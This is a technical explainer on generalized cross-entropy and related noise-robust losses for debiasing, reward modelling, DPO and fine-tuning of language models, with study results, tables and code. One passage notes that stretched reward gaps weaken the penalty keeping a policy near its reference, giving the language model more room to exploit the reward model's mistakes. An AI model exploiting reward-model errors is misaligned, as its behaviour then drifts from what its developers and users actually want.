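Lee, Park and colleagues (2022), in *Revisiting the Importance of Amplifying Bias for Debiasing*, found that even a GCE network learns something from the exceptions. They trained five networks with GCE for 1,000 steps each, then removed an example from the biased network's training data if most of the five gave its label a p below 0.99. On BFFHQ, a set of face photographs in which age and gender are correlated, this filtering raised the accuracy of Learning from Failure from 69.2% to 75.1% with 1% exceptions. With 5% exceptions, the original method reached 79.8%, below the 82.9% of ordinary training, so exaggerating a cue can do harm when the data contain enough exceptions for ordinary training to learn from. The filtered version reached 85.5%.

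Wrong labels cause more trouble because the second network concentrates on whatever the first one gets wrong. *Look Beyond Bias with Entropic Adversarial Data Augmentation* (2023) reports that with random labels on 1% of a Colored MNIST training set, Learning from Failure collapsed after a few iterations and never recovered, while the other methods in the comparison coped with the noise.

Ahn and Yun (2022), in *Denoising after Entropy-based Debiasing*, tested the combination of misleading cues and uniform label noise more widely. GCE gives too little weight to correctly labelled exceptions, while Learning from Failure gives too much to examples with wrong labels. Their method first trains a network on examples that are probably both typical and correctly labelled, then measures its uncertainty about each input using the entropy of its predicted probabilities. A typical input has low entropy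 even if its label is wrong, because the calculation ignores the label. An exception tends to have high entropy, because its cue and its content point to different classes. The method then trains the final network with GCE, sampling high-entropy examples more often.

| Dataset | Exceptions | Wrong labels | Log loss | Learning from Failure | GCE | Entropy sampling, then GCE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
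| Colored MNIST | 1% | 10% | 39.2% | 29.9% | 19.5% | 91.8% |
| Colored MNIST | 5% | 50% | 70.1% | 58.0% | 73.5% | 94.6% |
| Corrupted CIFAR-10 | 1% | 10% | 25.4% | 24.5% | 25.0% | 26.1% |
| BFFHQ | few | 10% | 71.4% | 54.4% | 68.5% | 75.2% |

The label errors in the first row were uniform, the kind GCE handles best, but GCE still did about half as well as log loss because it discounted correct labels. With more exceptions and more noise, GCE did slightly better than log loss. Entropy sampling gave a very large gain on coloured digits but a small one on the other two datasets, so the first row is a poor guide to how well the method would work elsewhere.

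### How common are patterned errors among raters?

Recent studies of preference data suggest that labeling errors usually depend on what the raters are comparing. None of the studies below measures how often length or tone misleads real raters, so the size of the problem is uncertain.

In *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference*, Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026) argue that complex or ambiguous prompts produce more disagreement than others. They ran Cleanlab, a program that finds suspicious labels, on five public datasets. It flagged 1.4% to 6.1% of the labels in three of them, including one labelled by a language model. In the other two, HH-RLHF and SHP, which were labelled by people, it flagged 39% and 48%.

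These figures are not error rates, since nobody relabelled the items. Cleanlab looks for labels that conflict with a model's predictions, so it has the same weakness as GCE. It can miss errors that the model has learned to predict, and it can flag correct labels that don't fit the pattern. A low figure therefore doesn't prove that a dataset is free of systematic errors. Pan and colleagues acknowledge that their own filtering method may similarly fail when the noise resembles a genuine pattern.

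In simulated tasks, researchers can check labels against the true reward, which a program can compute. *From Reward-Free Representations to Preferences* (2026) reports that human comparisons contradicted this reward 60% of the time in one dataset of robot-hand movements and 55% in another. Random guessing would be wrong only about half the time, so unless the samples were small, the raters must have been judging by something that conflicts with the programmed reward. No choice of q can correct labels that are wrong more often than right.

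AI raters also make systematic errors. In *Evaluating Feature Dependent Noise in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Kethireddy and Das (2026) had vision-language models choose between pictures of a task in progress. The smallest model was wrong 46% of the time when judging how well a cart balanced a pole, mostly on pairs that looked alike. On a harder football task, the largest model was wrong 30% of the time, and its errors also tended to involve similar images. In the cart task, a controller trained on the smallest model's choices did far better than one trained with uniform errors at the same rate. Confusing two nearly equal outcomes does little harm, so systematic errors are not always worse than uniform ones.

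Li, Kethireddy and Das also simulated several kinds of patterned error in walking and running tasks. They used RIME, a training method that filters out labels to which its reward model assigns a low probability, much as truncated GCE does. At a 10% noise rate, patterned errors led to a lower final score than uniform ones in 83% of comparisons, although scores varied widely between runs. On the running task, RIME was often worse than methods with no filter.

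Methods designed for random errors can also fail when labels have a length bias. Afzali, Afsharrad and colleagues (2025), in *One Goal, Many Challenges*, treat each label as coming either from the true preference or from a bias such as a taste for long answers. They added length bias to 30% of a dataset and trained language models on it. Of the five methods they tested, one that corrects for random label flips produced the longest answers, averaging 450 tokens (pieces of words), compared with 407 for its uncorrected counterpart. Because Afzali and colleagues added the bias themselves, the experiment is not evidence of how common it is.

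### Checks for patterned errors

The most direct check is to have someone relabel about 100 items to which the trained model gives a low p, mixed with another 100 chosen at random, without seeing the original labels. If wrong labels are much more common among the low-p items than in the random sample, GCE is discounting the right examples. If most of the low-p labels are correct, GCE is suppressing useful exceptions or examples that the model has not learned yet. In the length example, a model that has learned only "longer is better" gives a low p to 18 labels, all of them correct. The random sample matters because all 12 wrong labels are among the 82 with a high p.

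The new labels must not have the same bias as the old ones. A rater who also prefers long answers will confirm the errors, and another AI model from the same family may too. It helps to have the new raters check each claim against a source before choosing, or to use questions whose answers a program can verify.

The next step is to compare error rates across groups of inputs. For comparisons, the relabelled random sample can be split by whether the better answer is longer or shorter, more or less confident, and shown first or second. For classification, it can be split by true class, source and annotator. In the length example, the overall noise rate is 12%, but the rate is 0% where the longer answer is better and 40% where the shorter one is. A random sample of 200 pairs would contain about 60 in which the shorter answer is better, enough to estimate their error rate to within about 12 points.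 Distinguishing an error rate of 10% from one of 20% takes about 200 relabelled items in each group. With many groups, some will differ by chance, so a suspicious result needs to be checked on a second sample.

A third check is to measure how well the suspected cue alone predicts the labels. In the example, always choosing the longer answer matches 82% of the original labels but only 70% of the correct ones. A gap in this direction means the raters favour length more than quality justifies. If a cue predicts both sets equally well, it may still mislead the model, as colour did in Colored MNIST, but the raters are not the cause.

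Finally, it helps to compare log loss and GCE on a small test set of verified exceptions, such as pairs in which the better answer is shorter. Most of the harm doesn't show up in ordinary validation accuracy. In the example, the length rule scores 82% on the original labels and a perfect judge scores 88%, although the rule is wrong in 30% of pairs. If GCE does worse than log loss on the exceptions, the first steps should be to lower q and remove any cut-off. Collecting more comparisons between answers of similar length also helps, because length then predicts fewer of the labels.

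## Training a reward model on noisy comparisons

Developers collect comparisons like those in the length example mainly to train reward models. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a language model then learns to write answers that the reward model scores highly, so errors in the scores carry over into the language model's behaviour. Switching to GCE takes a one-line change to the reward model's loss. GCE makes the reward model less sensitive to wrong labels but also changes the size of its scores.

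### GCE for comparisons

The Bradley-Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952, assumes that the chance of a rater preferring answer A to answer B depends only on the reward gap g, which is A's score minus B's:

s = 1/(1 + e^(−g))

A gap of 0 means 50%, a gap of 1 means 73% and a gap of 3 means 95%. The usual training loss is −log s, with g taken as the chosen answer's score minus the rejected answer's. This is log loss with two classes, and s is the label probability p. GCE therefore becomes

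L_q = (1 − s^q)/q

In PyTorch, for any q above 0:

```python
gap = reward_chosen - reward_rejected
loss = -(torch.expm1(q * F.logsigmoid(gap)) / q).mean()
```

Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the language model on the comparisons without a separate reward model. It starts from the second stage of RLHF, which maximises the average reward minus β times a measure of how far the language model has moved from a fixed reference model. The best solution gives each answer y a probability π(y) proportional to π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β), where π_ref is the reference model's probability and r the reward. Solving for r gives β log(π(y)/π_ref(y)) plus a constant, which cancels out of the gap:

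g = β log(π(A)/π_ref(A)) − β log(π(B)/π_ref(B))

DPO puts this gap into the same loss, so GCE needs no further change.

The weight of a comparison is s^q(1 − s), where s is the probability the reward model assigns to the labeled preference. GCE starts slowly with many classes, but not with only two possible labels. A new reward model has s near 0.5 on every pair, so at q = 0.7 the gradient is 62% of the log-loss gradient. If the model later disagrees strongly with a label, with a reward gap of −4, the gradient for that comparison is only 6% of the log-loss gradient.

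In DPO, every pair starts at s = 0.5 because the language model begins as a copy of the reference model. GCE therefore begins like log loss with a smaller learning rate. A short training run may end before s differs enough between correctly and wrongly labeled pairs for GCE's weights to help.

Log loss may cope well with flipped labels in such a short run. Im and Li (2025), in *How Well Can Preference Optimization Generalize Under Noisy Feedback?*, study a broad family of DPO-type losses early in training, before the loss has fallen far. They prove that if the two kinds of preference form well-separated clusters and there are enough examples, the model ranks almost all new pairs correctly even at flip rates fairly close to 50%. When the clusters overlap, the model needs many more examples. The result requires the loss to have a negative slope at a gap of zero and bounded curvature, and GCE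 meets both conditions.

### How q stretches the reward gap

Suppose a share a of raters prefer A, and the model can set the gap for this pair freely. With two labels, the general minimiser derived earlier gives

g = log(a/(1 − a)) / (1 − q)

Log loss learns the observed log-odds, and GCE divides them by 1 − q.

| Raters who prefer A | Gap, log loss | Gap, q = 0.3 | Gap, q = 0.5 | Gap, q = 0.7 | Preference implied at q = 0.7 |
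|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | 0.20 | 0.29 | 0.40 | 0.67 | 66% |
| 70% | 0.85 | 1.21 | 1.69 | 2.82 | 94% |
| 90% | 2.20 | 3.14 | 4.39 | 7.32 | 99.9% |

At q = 1 there is no finite best gap, because MAE always favours more certainty in the majority's choice.

Reward gaps also have to add up, so the gap between A and C must equal the gap between A and B plus the gap between B and C. If raters follow the Bradley-Terry model exactly, dividing every gap by 1 − q preserves these sums. GCE then learns the true rewards multiplied by a constant, which is 3.3 at q = 0.7.

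### What larger gaps do later

A constant factor does not change which answer scores highest, so it makes no difference to a system that generates several answers and keeps the best one. It does matter in reinforcement learning, which uses the reward model's raw score as the reward, as *The Alignment Ceiling* (2023) describes. Multiplying all rewards by 3.3 has the same effect as dividing β by 3.3. Switching from log loss to q = 0.7 without changing β therefore weakens the penalty that keeps the language model close to the reference, which gives the language model more room to exploit the reward model's mistakes.

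Suppose the reference model gives answers A and B equally often, 70% of raters prefer A, and β = 1. A language model trained on rewards learned with log loss would then choose A over B 70% of the time. With rewards learned at q = 0.7, it would choose A 94% of the time.

The simplest correction is to multiply the rewards by 1 − q or, in DPO, to divide β by 1 − q. Fitting the multiplier on a few hundred carefully relabelled comparisons is better, because training rarely reaches the theoretical optimum exactly. Programs that divide rewards by their standard deviation already remove the constant factor.

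The stretched gap also affects people whose preferences differ from the majority's. If the 30% who chose B did so by preference rather than by mistake, GCE at q = 0.7 shrinks their implied share to 6%. Rescaling can restore that share on average, but it cannot recover distinctions the model failed to learn during training. Suppose the 30% are specialists who want shorter answers and can be identified by the wording of their questions. A model could learn to give them short answers, but once it predicts the majority's choice with 94% confidence, each specialist's label has a weight of 0.13, compared with 0.94 under log loss, so the model learns the distinction more slowly.

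### Why stretching does not undo flips

Random flips shrink the observed log-odds and GCE stretches them, but no single q cancels the noise for every preference. With 20% flips, as calculated earlier, cancelling it takes q = 0.41 for a 60% preference and q = 0.52 for a 90% one. The next table gives the gaps at that flip rate.

| True preference for A | True gap | Observed preference | Gap, log loss | Gap, q = 0.5 | Gap, q = 0.7 |
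|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.41 | 56% | 0.24 | 0.48 | 0.80 |
| 90% | 2.20 | 74% | 1.05 | 2.09 | 3.49 |
| 99% | 4.60 | 79.4% | 1.35 | 2.70 | 4.50 |

No single q works because flips shrink large gaps by a greater factor than small ones. The true gap in the bottom row is 11 times the one in the top row, but after the flips it is only 5.6 times as large, whatever the value of q. A q near 0.5 would be a reasonable compromise here if most preferences lay between 60% and 90%.

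Experiments that deliberately flip labels agree with the log-loss column. *Towards Data-Centric RLHF* (2024) reports that when 30% of the training labels were flipped, reward models kept most of their accuracy on all four datasets it tested, but their predicted preference probabilities moved towards 50%. A log-loss model that has not memorised its wrong labels may therefore already rank most pairs correctly, leaving GCE little room to improve accuracy.

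In practice the flip rate is also hard to know. *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II* (Wang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) cites agreement of about 63% between Anthropic's researchers and its crowd workers, and 73% among OpenAI's labellers. If every pair had a right answer and labellers erred independently, 73% agreement would mean that each labeller was wrong about 16% of the time. If they disagreed only because their tastes differ, the error rate would be zero and any stretching would be a distortion.

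### Choosing courses with q = 0.3

*LLM-Powered Preference Elicitation in Combinatorial Assignment* (Soumalias, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) tested GCE on comparisons made by a language model. Some business schools, including Wharton and Columbia, assign course places with Course Match, where students enter a value for each course and adjustments for pairs of courses. Students make mistakes in these entries. Soumalias and colleagues propose that each student also write a description of what she wants, which a language model then uses to judge which of two schedules she would prefer.

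All the students in the experiment were simulated:

1. A simulator generates a student's true values and a set of entries containing mistakes. Its error rates match those of a laboratory experiment with real students.
2. A small language model, Llama 3.1 8B, turns the true values into a written description without numbers.
3. A neural network learns the student's values from her entries.
4. A language model reads the description and compares pairs of five-course schedules. The system picks pairs about which the network is uncertain and which may include very good schedules.
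5. The network trains further on these answers, using GCE on the sigmoid of the difference in value.
6. The student receives the schedule that the network values most, and the simulator scores it using her true values. Places are unlimited, so students do not compete.

After 300 comparisons, GCE scored 119.3 and binary log loss scored 108.3, on a scale where the schedule chosen from the entries alone scores 100. The language model's answers were right about 72% of the time. Both losses had the same amount of compute for tuning, and GCE scored higher at every number of comparisons. An earlier system scored 114.2 in the same simulation after students answered 20 comparisons themselves.

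GCE's lead over log loss is large but imprecise. The comparison averages 50 simulated students, and even when averaged over 100, GCE's score has a 95% margin of 6.5 points. The very small p-value that Soumalias and colleagues report for GCE is from a comparison with the schedule from the entries alone, not with log loss.

The value q = 0.3 came from a search between 0.001 and 1. In theory, it makes the learned reward gaps 1.4 times the log-odds. The search tuned seven other settings at the same time, including the learning rate, and averaged only ten runs for each combination, so it is weak evidence that 0.3 is better than, say, 0.2 or 0.5.

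### Is accuracy above 50% enough?

Soumalias and colleagues also state that the student's true values minimise the training loss on the language model's answers, as long as the model answers more than half of the comparisons correctly. Their proof uses Ghosh and colleagues' theorem for symmetric losses. They describe GCE as symmetric, but this is true only at q = 1.

The guarantee fails even at q = 1 (MAE). Doubling all of a student's values widens every gap and lowers the expected loss, so her true values do not minimise it even when every answer is correct.

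If the language model is right more than half the time on a particular pair, the reward gap that minimizes expected loss for that pair has the correct sign. But the size of that gap depends on the language model's accuracy, not on how strongly the student prefers one schedule. At 72% accuracy, the best gap is 0.94 under log loss and 1.35 under GCE with q = 0.3, whether she slightly prefers one schedule or would hate the other. Log loss also gives the correct sign, so the sign cannot explain GCE's lead.

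Soumalias and colleagues varied the accuracy by replacing the language model with simulated answers that were wrong at random:

| Accuracy of answers | Value of schedule | Students better off than without comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 126.5 | 84.5% |
| 65% | 118.0 | 71.9% |
| 60% | 104.3 | 52.9% |
| 55% | 85.8 | 26.1% |

At 55% accuracy, students ended up well below the 100 they would have had with no comparisons, probably because there were too few answers. Detecting the same preference takes more than 15 times as many answers at 55% accuracy as at 70%, and until there are enough, the random errors overwrite what the network learned from the student's own entries. The settings were tuned at about 72% accuracy, so a lower learning rate or fewer passes through the answers might have avoided the drop.

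The language model's errors could do more damage than random ones. When the written descriptions were cut to about 80 words, the language model was still right 68% of the time, but the schedules averaged only 106.5, with a margin of 8.3. Random errors gave 118.0, even at a lower accuracy of 65%. A short description may not mention that two courses overlap, so the language model can make the same mistake every time those courses appear together. GCE offers little protection against such repeated errors.

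### Other losses for noisy comparisons

Several other methods deal with wrong comparisons, and some move the reward gap in the opposite direction from GCE. The table gives the best gap for a pair where 70% of the labels favour A.

| Method | Setting | Best gap | Implied preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distributionally robust DPO (DPO-PRO) | ρ = 0.1 | 0.22 | 56% |
| Label smoothing | 20% | 0.49 | 62% |
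| Log loss | none | 0.85 | 70% |
| GCE | q = 0.3 | 1.21 | 77% |
| Correction for known flips | 20% | 1.61 | 83% |
| GCE | q = 0.7 | 2.82 | 94% |
| ROPO's loss | α = 14 | 3.00 | 95% |
| MAE | q = 1 | no limit | 100% |

**Label smoothing** replaces each label with a mixture, such as 80% for the chosen answer and 20% for the other. This keeps the model's predicted probability for any single label from getting too close to 1, but it also shrinks the reward gaps between answers, which flipped labels have already shrunk. The DPO version is called cDPO.

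Wang, Zheng and colleagues used smoothing more selectively. They trained ten reward models on Anthropic's HH-RLHF comparisons and, for each pair, averaged the gap between the scores of the response the rater preferred and the one the rater rejected. The average gap was negative, contradicting the rater's label, on about a quarter of the training pairs. In the validation data, GPT-4 agreed with the label on 96% of the 500 pairs with the highest average gap and on only 16% of the 500 with the lowest. They smoothed the ambiguous labels and reversed the most suspect ones, and the reversal improved validation accuracy. Reversal uses information that GCE discards, because when there are only two possible labels and one is wrong, the other must be right. But it can also make a correct but unusual label wrong, whereas GCE would only reduce that label's influence.

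**Loss correction** assumes that labels flip at random at a known rate η. The version for DPO is called rDPO, and Shashidhar, Ritik and colleagues (2025), in *Inducing Robustness in a 2-dimensional Direct Preference Optimisation Paradigm*, credit it to Chowdhury and colleagues. Its loss is

((1 − η)(−log s) + η log(1 − s)) / (1 − 2η)

This loss equals the log loss on clean labels when averaged over the random flips, so it recovers all three true gaps in the 20% table, which no q can do. But it is sensitive to the assumed flip rate. If the true rate is 20%, assuming 10% gives a gap of 1.39 instead of 2.20 for the 90% preference, and assuming 30% makes the best gap infinite. The correction also does not prevent memorisation, because at η = 0.2 a label keeps a weight of at least a third however well the model already fits it.

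**ROPO** combines log loss with MAE, much like symmetric cross-entropy. At the recommended α = 14, MAE has 14 times the weight of log loss. The full method also filters out suspect comparisons.

Nishimori, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *On Symmetric Losses for Robust Policy Optimization with Noisy Preferences*, prove that a reward model needs only to rank answers correctly for RLHF to improve on the reference model. They acknowledge that symmetric losses, which include MAE, lose the sizes of the rewards. Their claim that these losses are also robust when raters consistently favour one source, such as GPT-4 over GPT-3.5, is too strong. Suppose GPT-4's answer is better in 80 of 100 pairs, and raters label all of those correctly but wrongly choose GPT-4's answer in 8 of the other 20. A model that always chooses GPT-4 is wrong on 20 pairs and contradicts 12 labels. A model that is wrong on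 10 of the 80 pairs and right on the other 20 is more accurate but contradicts 18 labels, so it has the higher training loss under MAE. The proof does work for a bias towards whichever answer appears first, if the order is random.

**Distributionally robust DPO** minimises the loss under the worst label distribution within some distance of the observed one. *Lightweight Robust Direct Preference Optimization* (Kim, Verma and colleagues, 2025) introduces a version called DPO-PRO, which needs a vote share or probability for each pair. If 70% of votes favour A and ρ is set to 0.1, DPO-PRO allows for a share as low as 56%, so the model learns to be cautious where raters disagree. With one yes-or-no label per pair, it reduces to ordinary DPO.

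An earlier method with the same name, Dr.DPO, works very differently. Its loss is −(1/q) log(average of s^q), where q = 1/β′ and β′ is its robustness setting. Both this loss and GCE fall as the average of s^q rises, so they have the same minimiser over a full dataset, and tests of Dr.DPO are indirect tests of GCE.

**Learned weights** come from a small network instead of a fixed formula such as s^q. *Metadata-Free Meta-Reweighted Direct Preference Optimization Under Noisy Preference Labels* (Qu, Li and Yuan, 2026) shows that when a comparison's two possible labels are weighted, the fitted reward gap equals the observed log-odds plus the logarithm of the ratio of the weights. Suitable weights could therefore restore every true gap. GCE's weights, s^q and (1 − s)^q, add q times the gap, so the fitted gap is again the observed log-odds divided by 1 − q.

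Qu and colleagues learn the weights without clean labels. They translate each prompt into Chinese and back, and adjust the weights so that the language model keeps the same preference between the two answers. This assumes that stable preferences are usually correct, which may not hold if there is a consistent bias towards longer answers.

Two other methods also treat each pair separately. *When Human Preferences Flip* (2025) describes a model that uses features such as the reward gap to estimate the probability that each pair's label has been flipped. Pan and colleagues compare each label with the model's predictions for similar texts and leave out the share of labels that fit worst.

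### How the methods compare in tests

Nishimori and colleagues tested MAE on a small reward model that judged which of two handwritten digits was larger. With 20% of the labels flipped, the model reached 85.6% accuracy with MAE and 73.9% with log loss. With 40% flipped, it reached 68.8% and 58.3%. Flips alone should not change the order the model learns with log loss, so memorisation over the 100 epochs of training is a likely cause of the decline with log loss.

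They then trained Llama-3.2 3B with DPO for one epoch on 20,000 comparisons from HH-RLHF or UltraFeedback, a set labelled by GPT-4. GPT-4o-mini judged how often the model's answers were more helpful than reference answers:

| Dataset | Added flips | DPO | cDPO | rDPO | ROPO's loss | MAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 0% | 84.5% | 84.3% | 84.4% | 86.3% | 85.8% |
| HH-RLHF | 20% | 81.8% | 80.8% | 81.6% | 83.6% | 84.4% |
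| HH-RLHF | 40% | 79.6% | 79.7% | 79.7% | 81.2% | 82.1% |
| UltraFeedback | 0% | 60.3% | 60.2% | 60.4% | 62.9% | 63.3% |
| UltraFeedback | 20% | 58.3% | 56.8% | 58.1% | 62.9% | 63.5% |
| UltraFeedback | 40% | 55.5% | 54.4% | 55.2% | 58.4% | 60.7% |

MAE beat DPO in every row, by 1.3 to 5.2 points. Without added flips, DPO, cDPO and rDPO all use the same loss, so the differences of up to 0.2 points between them roughly indicate how much results vary by chance. Nishimori and colleagues used the same β and learning rate for every loss, so part of MAE's lead could come from moving the language model a different distance from the reference model. A fairer test would tune β for each loss.

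The rDPO column is hard to interpret because the formula in the appendix adds the correction term where it should subtract it, which turns the correction into a form of label smoothing. If the experiments used that formula, they did not test rDPO.

Qu and colleagues found an advantage for rDPO. They trained Llama-2-7B on Reddit summaries (TL;DR) and HH-RLHF dialogues, then used GPT-5.1 to compare each method's answers with those of ordinary DPO on 800 prompts. A score of 1 means equal numbers of wins and losses, and 1.4 means that wins exceeded losses by 40% of the prompts.

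| Task | Flips | cDPO | rDPO | Dr.DPO | Fixed weight s | Learned weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TL;DR | 20% | 0.78 | 1.33 | 1.44 | 1.44 | 1.48 |
| TL;DR | 30% | 0.76 | 1.41 | 1.52 | 1.53 | 1.53 |
| TL;DR | 40% | 0.85 | 1.41 | 1.37 | 1.37 | 1.50 |
| HH-RLHF | 20% | 0.79 | 1.25 | 1.40 | 1.45 | 1.45 |
| HH-RLHF | 30% | 0.79 | 1.33 | 1.44 | 1.49 | 1.61 |
| HH-RLHF | 40% | 0.91 | 1.22 | 1.24 | 1.20 | 1.24 |

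The "fixed weight s" column shows results from multiplying each log-loss gradient by s. This gives the gradient of MAE if training treats the weight as a constant, as it does in the paper's main method. If so, MAE clearly beat DPO in all six rows and came close to the learned weights in four. With 800 prompts, differences of less than about 0.1 could be due to chance. The learned weights worked best where they could separate correct labels from flipped ones. On summaries with 20% flips, correct labels had an average weight of 0.72 and flipped ones 0.33, compared with 0.52 and 0.50 on dialogues with 40% flips.

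Dr.DPO did less well in tests by Kim and colleagues, who trained Phi-3-mini on UltraFeedback. With 30% flips, a language-model judge preferred Dr.DPO's answers to those in the dataset 38.8% of the time, compared with 36.2% for DPO and at most 35.2% for DPO-PRO. With 60% flips, Dr.DPO fell to 25.5%, below DPO's 27.0% and DPO-PRO's best of 29.0%. This is unsurprising, since stretching the gaps makes results worse when most labels are wrong. DPO-PRO's caution hurt its results on cleaner data. In a public-health task without added noise, DPO-PRO won 35.3% of comparisons and DPO won 55.0%, while with 30% flips DPO-PRO won 63.9% and DPO won 45.0%.

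Few studies seem to have directly tested GCE with q between 0 and 1 on language-model rewards. The course study trained a small network on students' values, and the DPO tests above mostly concern MAE or closely related losses. Some reward models learn from ratings of single answers, for example on a five-point scale, but none of these studies tests GCE on such data. GCE would apply directly, as in any five-class problem, but it would ignore the order of the ratings, so it would treat a 4 recorded as a 5 the same as a 4 recorded as a 1.

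## Fine-tuning language models and rewarding correct answers

Developers train language models on complete example answers, such as worked solutions to maths problems, as well as on comparisons. Every word of an example acts as a label, and the GCE formula applies unchanged. The best q depends heavily on how well the model already predicts the examples.

### A loss for every token

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. Fine-tuning on an example answer is therefore a series of classification problems. If p_t is the probability of the example's token at position t, given the question and all earlier tokens, the GCE loss on the answer is

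Σ_t (1 − p_t^q)/q

With the function `gce_loss` from the section on running the training, this takes two lines:

```python
keep = labels != -100
loss = gce_loss(scores[keep], labels[keep], q)
```

The scores at each position must already line up with the token they predict. The label −100 commonly marks padding and the tokens of the question, which the model does not have to learn to write.

For a pretrained language model, the starting p is a better guide to choosing q than the size of the vocabulary. The earlier advice to lower q as the number of classes grows was for untrained networks, where p starts near 1/c. A vocabulary often has more than 100,000 tokens, but a pretrained model already gives most tokens in ordinary text a p far above 1/c.

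As in image classification, a low p can mean that the example is wrong or that the model has not learned something yet. It can also mean that the example differs from what a capable model would have written. A worked solution may begin "Let x be the price" where the model would have begun "We know that". Both openings are acceptable, but log loss pushes the model hard to copy the example's wording.

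### Maths, medicine and puzzles

Li and colleagues report comparing fine-tuning losses across 8 base models, 27 benchmarks and 7 domains, although they name more than 8 models in their experiments. Most of the comparisons are between log loss and q = 1, but they also tried values of q up to 10, well outside GCE's original range. At q = 10, the weight p^q(1 − p) peaks at p = 0.91, so training concentrates on tokens the model already favours. A token with p = 0.5 keeps only 0.1% of its log-loss gradient.

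For maths, they trained each model for one epoch on 67,000 worked solutions, with the same learning rate for every loss. They also tested log loss restricted to tokens with p of at least 0.2, which is truncated GCE in the limit of q = 0. The table shows average accuracy on five sets of maths problems:

| Base model | Before training | Log loss | Log loss, p ≥ 0.2 only | q = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
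| LLaMA-3.1-8B | 0.9% | 6.5% | 10.3% | 10.6% |
| DeepSeekMath-7B | 2.5% | 11.1% | 18.7% | 19.1% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 15.0% | 17.0% | 32.0% | 32.8% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 20.2% | 22.7% | 38.2% | 36.5% |

For the last model, q = 1 beat log loss by 14 points, and the cut-off beat log loss by 15. On the 2024 AIME, a hard competition, log loss lowered the same model's accuracy from 6.0% to 2.7%, while q = 1 raised it from 6.0% to 8.8%.

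Unlike in an untrained image classifier, the cut-off works here from the first step because the model already gives most tokens a p above 0.2. In a further test on Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, Li and colleagues attributed most of the poor result from log loss to the 10% of tokens with the lowest starting p.

The choice of loss made little difference on medical questions. Across ten benchmarks, log loss led by an average of 1.7, 1.3 and 0.1 points on three models and trailed by 0.3 on the fourth. Li and colleagues attribute these differences to statistical variation.

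The third task used puzzles in which a word appears in large letters drawn with keyboard characters. Models see few of these in pretraining. After training on 40,000 puzzles with log loss, Qwen2.5-7B gave exactly the right answer 35.2% of the time, and the other three models did so about 1% of the time. After training with q = 1, none of the four models gave an exactly right answer. Training with q = 1 also lowered Qwen2.5-7B's score for partial similarity to the right answer from 45 to 10, whereas log loss raised it to 82.

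Results in other domains followed the same pattern. Training with q = 1 raised the average coding score of Qwen2.5-Coder-7B from 63.6% to 77.8%, compared with 74.7% for log loss. Li and colleagues also trained two models on instructions in seven languages that the models handled poorly, including Yoruba and Nepali. There, log loss beat q = 1 by 4.6 points on one model and 2.9 on the other.

### Using the starting p to choose q

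Li and colleagues measured the average p on the training texts before any fine-tuning:

| Domain | Average starting p | Better loss |
|---|---|---|
| Maths | 0.76 to 0.81 | q = 1, or log loss with a cut-off |
| Medicine | 0.50 to 0.59 | no clear difference |
| Letter puzzles | 0.01 to 0.07 | log loss |

The gradient weights explain most of this. At q = 1, a token with p = 0.8 keeps 80% of its log-loss gradient, while one with p = 0.01 keeps 1%. Nearly every token in the puzzles had a similarly low probability, so a high q left the model with very little to learn from. When Li and colleagues varied q between 0.1 and 10, accuracy on the puzzles was highest at 0.1 and fell quickly as q approached 1. On maths, accuracy rose with q, peaked near 1 and then stayed about level.

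The measurement takes only one pass of the base model over a few hundred example answers, recording p for every token. If the average p is near 0.8, it makes sense to compare q = 1 with log loss. If it is near 0.5, the choice of loss probably matters less than data quality. If it is close to zero, log loss or a q of about 0.1 is the better starting point.

The average p can mislead when a few tokens carry all the new information. Suppose a model gives p = 0.9 to each of the first five words of "The treaty was signed in 1648" and 0.02 to the date. The average is 0.75, about the same as for maths. But the date is the only thing to learn, and at q = 1 its gradient is only 2% of the log-loss gradient. A cut-off at 0.2 removes that gradient altogether. The low-p tokens are therefore worth checking as well as the average.

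A cut-off is also risky when the aim is to change what a model does. Suppose developers want a model to decline certain requests, and the first word of a refusal has p = 0.01. With a cut-off at 0.2, training teaches the model how to continue a refusal but doesn't directly make it more likely to begin one. In use, the model has to generate that first word itself, so it may keep answering these requests. A q near 1 causes a milder form of the same problem.

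### Does a stronger model always favour a higher q?

Li and colleagues attribute the pattern to how much the base model already knows. Larger models tended to benefit more from q = 1. On maths, the advantage of q = 1 over log loss grew as the Qwen2.5 models increased from 3 to 32 billion parameters. On general instructions, a judge preferred the q = 1 model's answers to the log-loss model's 41% of the time at 3 billion parameters, 50% at 7 billion and 58% at 14 billion.

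The second trend may not be due to model size alone. Li and colleagues write that they changed only the size of the base model, but their appendix lists different learning rates (5 × 10⁻⁵, 2 × 10⁻⁶ and 10⁻⁶) and batch sizes (8, 4 and 2) for the three sizes. All the base models also date from 2024, so the results provide little direct evidence about much stronger current models.

Label quality matters separately from the model's knowledge. Li and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-14B on OpenBookQA, a set of school-level science questions, once with the original labels and once after making some of them wrong. Before training, the model answered 82% of the questions correctly. With clean labels, accuracy rose to 95.0% under log loss and 93.4% at q = 1. With noisy labels, it fell to 27.0% under log loss but rose to 91.6% at q = 1. Li and colleagues classify the clean run as a weak-model case and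 the noisy run as a strong-model case, although both use the same base model.

The collapse to 27% accuracy under log loss is hard to explain. That is close to guessing on questions with four options, yet Li and colleagues describe the added noise only as small. A small share of random errors should leave the right answer the most common one, and a single epoch gives the model little time to memorise the wrong labels. The result favours a high q on noisy labels, but the experiment needs repeating at a stated noise rate to confirm the size of the gap.

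Their theorem also depends on label errors. It compares how fast log loss and the q = 1 loss improve the model's accuracy at the very start of training. Log loss is faster for a model that knows almost nothing, while q = 1 is faster for a strong model, but only if the share of tokens that differ from the correct ones is above some threshold. With no such tokens, log loss is faster for the strong model too. The proof assumes that the model's scores can all change independently, which is not true of a real network.

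### Multiplying each token's loss by its probability

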